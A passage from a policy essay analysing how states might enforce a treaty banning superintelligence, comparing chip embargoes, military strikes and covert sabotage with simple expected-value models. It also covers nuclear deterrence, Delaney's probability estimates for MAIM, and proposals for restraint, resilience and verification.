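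Withholding chips can delay a violator as long as bombing can. Suppose a violator doubles its chips and improves its methods sixfold every year, and needs 1,000 times its present capacity to build a forbidden system. It will take ln(1,000)/ln(12) = 2.8 years. If nobody sells it any more chips, it has only better methods to rely on and will take ln(1,000)/ln(6) = 3.9 years. The delay is 1.1 years, slightly longer than the 0.9 years from destroying 90% of its chips while it can still buy new ones.

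The comparison changes when the violator is close to its goal. If it needs only ten times its present capacity, withholding chips delays it by about four months, while the strike still delays it by eleven months. Governments that want to avoid bombing therefore have to cut off the supply of chips early, when they have the least evidence.

Withholding chips from a violator is a form of joint enforcement, and it has the usual weakness that each seller would rather others lost the sales. Few countries can make the most advanced chips, so fewer governments have to agree than in an ordinary trade embargo. But a violator that makes its own chips, as China does, can withstand the embargo better than one that must import them.

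### Four possible violators

Whether a state would go beyond sanctions depends heavily on who the violator is. Suppose the striker is a great power that values each year of delay at 20 units, four times as much as the state in the earlier example does. Against a small country, it has a 0.8 chance of destroying 90% of the computing power. Against China or the United States, it has a 0.5 chance of causing serious damage, which would leave China with 30% of its computing power or the United States with 50%. American data centres are harder to cripple because they are numerous, varied and owned by many companies. Methods improve sixfold a year in all four cases.

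A state loses 6 units if it attacks a small state without nuclear weapons. It loses 40 if it attacks a great power's close ally, because the protector may retaliate. Attacking China or the United States carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 5,000 units, so the expected loss is 500.

| Violator | Chance of success | Delay in years | Expected gain | Expected cost | Value of a year above which a strike pays |
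|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state without nuclear weapons | 0.8 | 1.3 | 20.8 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Close ally of a great power | 0.8 | 1.3 | 20.8 | 40 | 38 |
| China | 0.5 | 0.7 | 7 | 500 | About 1,430 |
| United States | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 500 | 2,500 |

Only the small state is in danger of attack. China and the United States would both gain by attacking it, so each might wait for the other, but the chance that neither acts is only about 8%, or (6/20.8)^2. The ally is safe from everyone except perhaps its protector, which could stop it more easily by threatening to withdraw its protection or its chips. The protector might choose not to, just as the United States eased its pressure on Pakistan when it needed Pakistani help.

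China and the United States have the leading AI companies, so a treaty would most need to stop violations by those two countries. In this example, attacking China is worthwhile only if the benefit of a year's delay exceeds a quarter of the loss from a nuclear war. For an attack on the United States, the benefit must exceed half of that loss. Someone who believes that superintelligence could cause human extinction might value a year's delay that highly. If extinction would be ten times as bad as a nuclear war, attacking the United States is worthwhile if a year's delay cuts the chance of extinction by more than 5 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible if researchers are a few years from learning to control superintelligence. If they are decades away or the danger is small, the attack would be reckless.

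Better methods will also put a forbidden system within reach of more countries. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and the methods spread, training that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 460 in three years. There would then be many more small violators that a great power could safely attack, but each would be much harder to find.

### Whether AI would cancel nuclear deterrence

James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks superintelligence is very unlikely to overcome nuclear weapons, though some people expect it to locate every missile or stop every warhead. If it could, rivals would have much more to fear from the first state to build it. In his contribution to the 2025 collection, Fearon argues that a country can protect its ability to retaliate by keeping its control systems off computer networks, building decoys and choosing at random where to move its weapons. Even a superintelligence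 could not predict a random choice without information about how it was made.

Destroying a nuclear arsenal in one attack would require thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack under real conditions. Even a leader with a superintelligent adviser could not be confident it would work. Fearon compares conventional wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

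If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons make a lone enforcer less likely. Attacking a nuclear-armed violator would be very dangerous, and a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons has less to fear from a rival's AI, so it has less need to attack. Non-nuclear states would still have reason to fear domination, but they are the least able to attack a great power.

His argument does not cover loss of control. He writes that he has no considered views on AI systems that threaten security through their own agency. He also warns that if people assume AGI could have any imaginable power, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. He offers this as a reason to limit such speculation, but Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion from his own fears in 2023.

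Governments may also act on beliefs that Fearon would call wrong. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect from AGI than on what it can do. A government that wrongly believed its nuclear weapons were about to become useless might still attack. CNAS's 2026 report describes reaching AGI as only a first step, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which CNAS says could sometimes be unworkable. Leaders who shared this view would have less reason to panic.

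### Why an enforcer might still appear

The four-violator example assumes an open attack. Most of the 70 attacks on nuclear programs that Horschig counted were covert, and a government might sabotage an AI project covertly too. Suppose sabotage has a 0.5 chance of delaying the project by two months, and the state carrying it out expects to lose 1 unit by trying. If that state values a year of delay at 20 units, its expected gain is 0.5 × (2/12) × 20 = 1.7 units. This exceeds the expected loss, so the state acts even against a nuclear power, and it may do so repeatedly.

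A state might become an enforcer without deciding to. An AI Frontiers reply to MAIM's critics points out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and military cyber commands prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. On this view, China and the United States would watch each other closely even if no treaty required it, and each would have the means to sabotage the other's projects.

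Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has quantified this argument. He divides MAIM into three claims and treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

| Claim | His probability | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI improves itself | Nuclear weapons would still protect China |
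| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China would not trust American promises | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Leaders may not want to look weak |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgments, and he notes that the third claim affects the second, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Lowering all three by 10 percentage points would give 15%, and raising them all by 10 points would give 39%. The second claim is also hard to meet, because when methods improve sixfold a year, a six-month delay requires destroying about 59% of the computing power or doing equivalent damage.

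Delaney's estimate assumes there is no treaty, and a treaty could raise it. Two governments that had signed a ban would presumably both believe in the danger already. A leader could also present backing down as returning to a promise rather than giving in to a threat. If these changes raised the first probability to 90% and the third to 80%, the estimate would rise to 43%. This is the best case for expecting a single enforcer, with each of the two strongest states policing the other out of self-interest and both policing everyone else.

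### Why the two strongest states are poor enforcers

If the United States or China crippled the other's AI industry, it would gain a large lead in AI. The other parties would then have to rely on its willingness to obey the ban, because no equal would be left to enforce it. Israel could bomb an Iraqi reactor without changing the nuclear balance between the great powers, but an attack on Chinese or American AI would change the balance the treaty was meant to preserve. Even a state that wanted the ban enforced might therefore prefer that nobody struck.

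The threat of attack could also make both sides hurry. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack, which rewards speed and secrecy. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. But Delaney thinks computing power is currently concentrated enough to be fairly easy to sabotage. They may both be right, because disrupting one leading project is much easier than crippling a whole industry. However, enforcing a treaty that bans superintelligence also requires stopping the projects that would replace the leading one.

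A violator can also prepare against an attack. Mueller describes three ways to avert one, and each changes a different part of the strike condition.

A state can hide its AI projects, harden them or spread them over more sites, which makes a strike less likely to succeed and shortens the delay it would cause. It can threaten to retaliate, which increases the harm the striker can expect. It can also reassure its rivals that it will not use AI against them, which makes each year of delay worth less to them.

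Protecting sites is expensive from the start, and an attacker may find the one site the owner neglected. Threats of retaliation are hard to believe when an attack is small, and useless when the victim cannot tell who carried it out. Reassurance works slowly between governments that distrust each other. Protection can also undermine reassurance, since a state that makes itself invulnerable looks more threatening.

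States that obey the treaty have the same reasons to protect themselves, because a striker might attack one of them by mistake. Yet enforcement by force works only if data centres stay vulnerable and outsiders can see what happens in them. According to Delaney, someone who wanted MAIM to succeed might recommend that companies build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see in. A government that followed this advice would be asking its companies to stay exposed to foreign sabotage, and probably to theft, so that other countries could be sure it was obeying the treaty.

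### Restraint and resilience

Several proposals from 2026 would reduce the reasons to attack instead of relying on attacks. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor each other closely, keep pace in AI, and make their societies more resilient to attacks and accidents. He argues that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence because it relies on a standing threat to disarm the other side by striking first, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to do so.

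He assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country gains complete control at a single moment. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, governments may have much less time than he expects. He also wrote that neither government seemed to be thinking about such attacks, but by August a former American official was urging the US government to rehearse one.

A promise not to attack doesn't show what a country would do once it had superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it was dominant and then break it. If, for example, it stood to gain 1,000 units from dominance and lose 50 in reputation, rivals would have little reason to trust the promise. A later president might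 also have different aims from the one who made the promise.

Patell and Guest answer that rivals will not be certain of the danger. Suppose China sees a 30% chance that AI can make a country dominant, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 40% chance that it would then try to destroy the Chinese state. The chance of all three is 6%. If China would go to war at 5%, persuading it that the last chance was only 20% would lower the total to 3% and prevent the war, even though China still did not fully trust the United States. The measures they discuss include public commitments and design rules that would stop American AI systems from helping to overthrow foreign governments.

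Other researchers reach similar recommendations from different starting points. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, however it unfolds, rather than try to win or slow the race. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as a core part of competing in AI. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, partly because the United States has nuclear weapons.

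These proposals address the fear of a rival's dominance much better than the risk of losing control of AI. A country with secure nuclear weapons and robust power grids can survive a rival's lead. It cannot rely on either against a system that no government controls, and a promise from Washington would not bind such a system. Supporters of the draft treaties would also object that restraint and resilience let the dangerous research continue.

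Delaney recommends research into verification, so that governments could check whether others were keeping to an agreement to pause or limit AI. Better verification would reduce false alarms for a single state considering a strike, and let a state that obeyed the rules prove it. It would also help governments enforcing the treaty together agree on who had broken it before deciding whether to use force.
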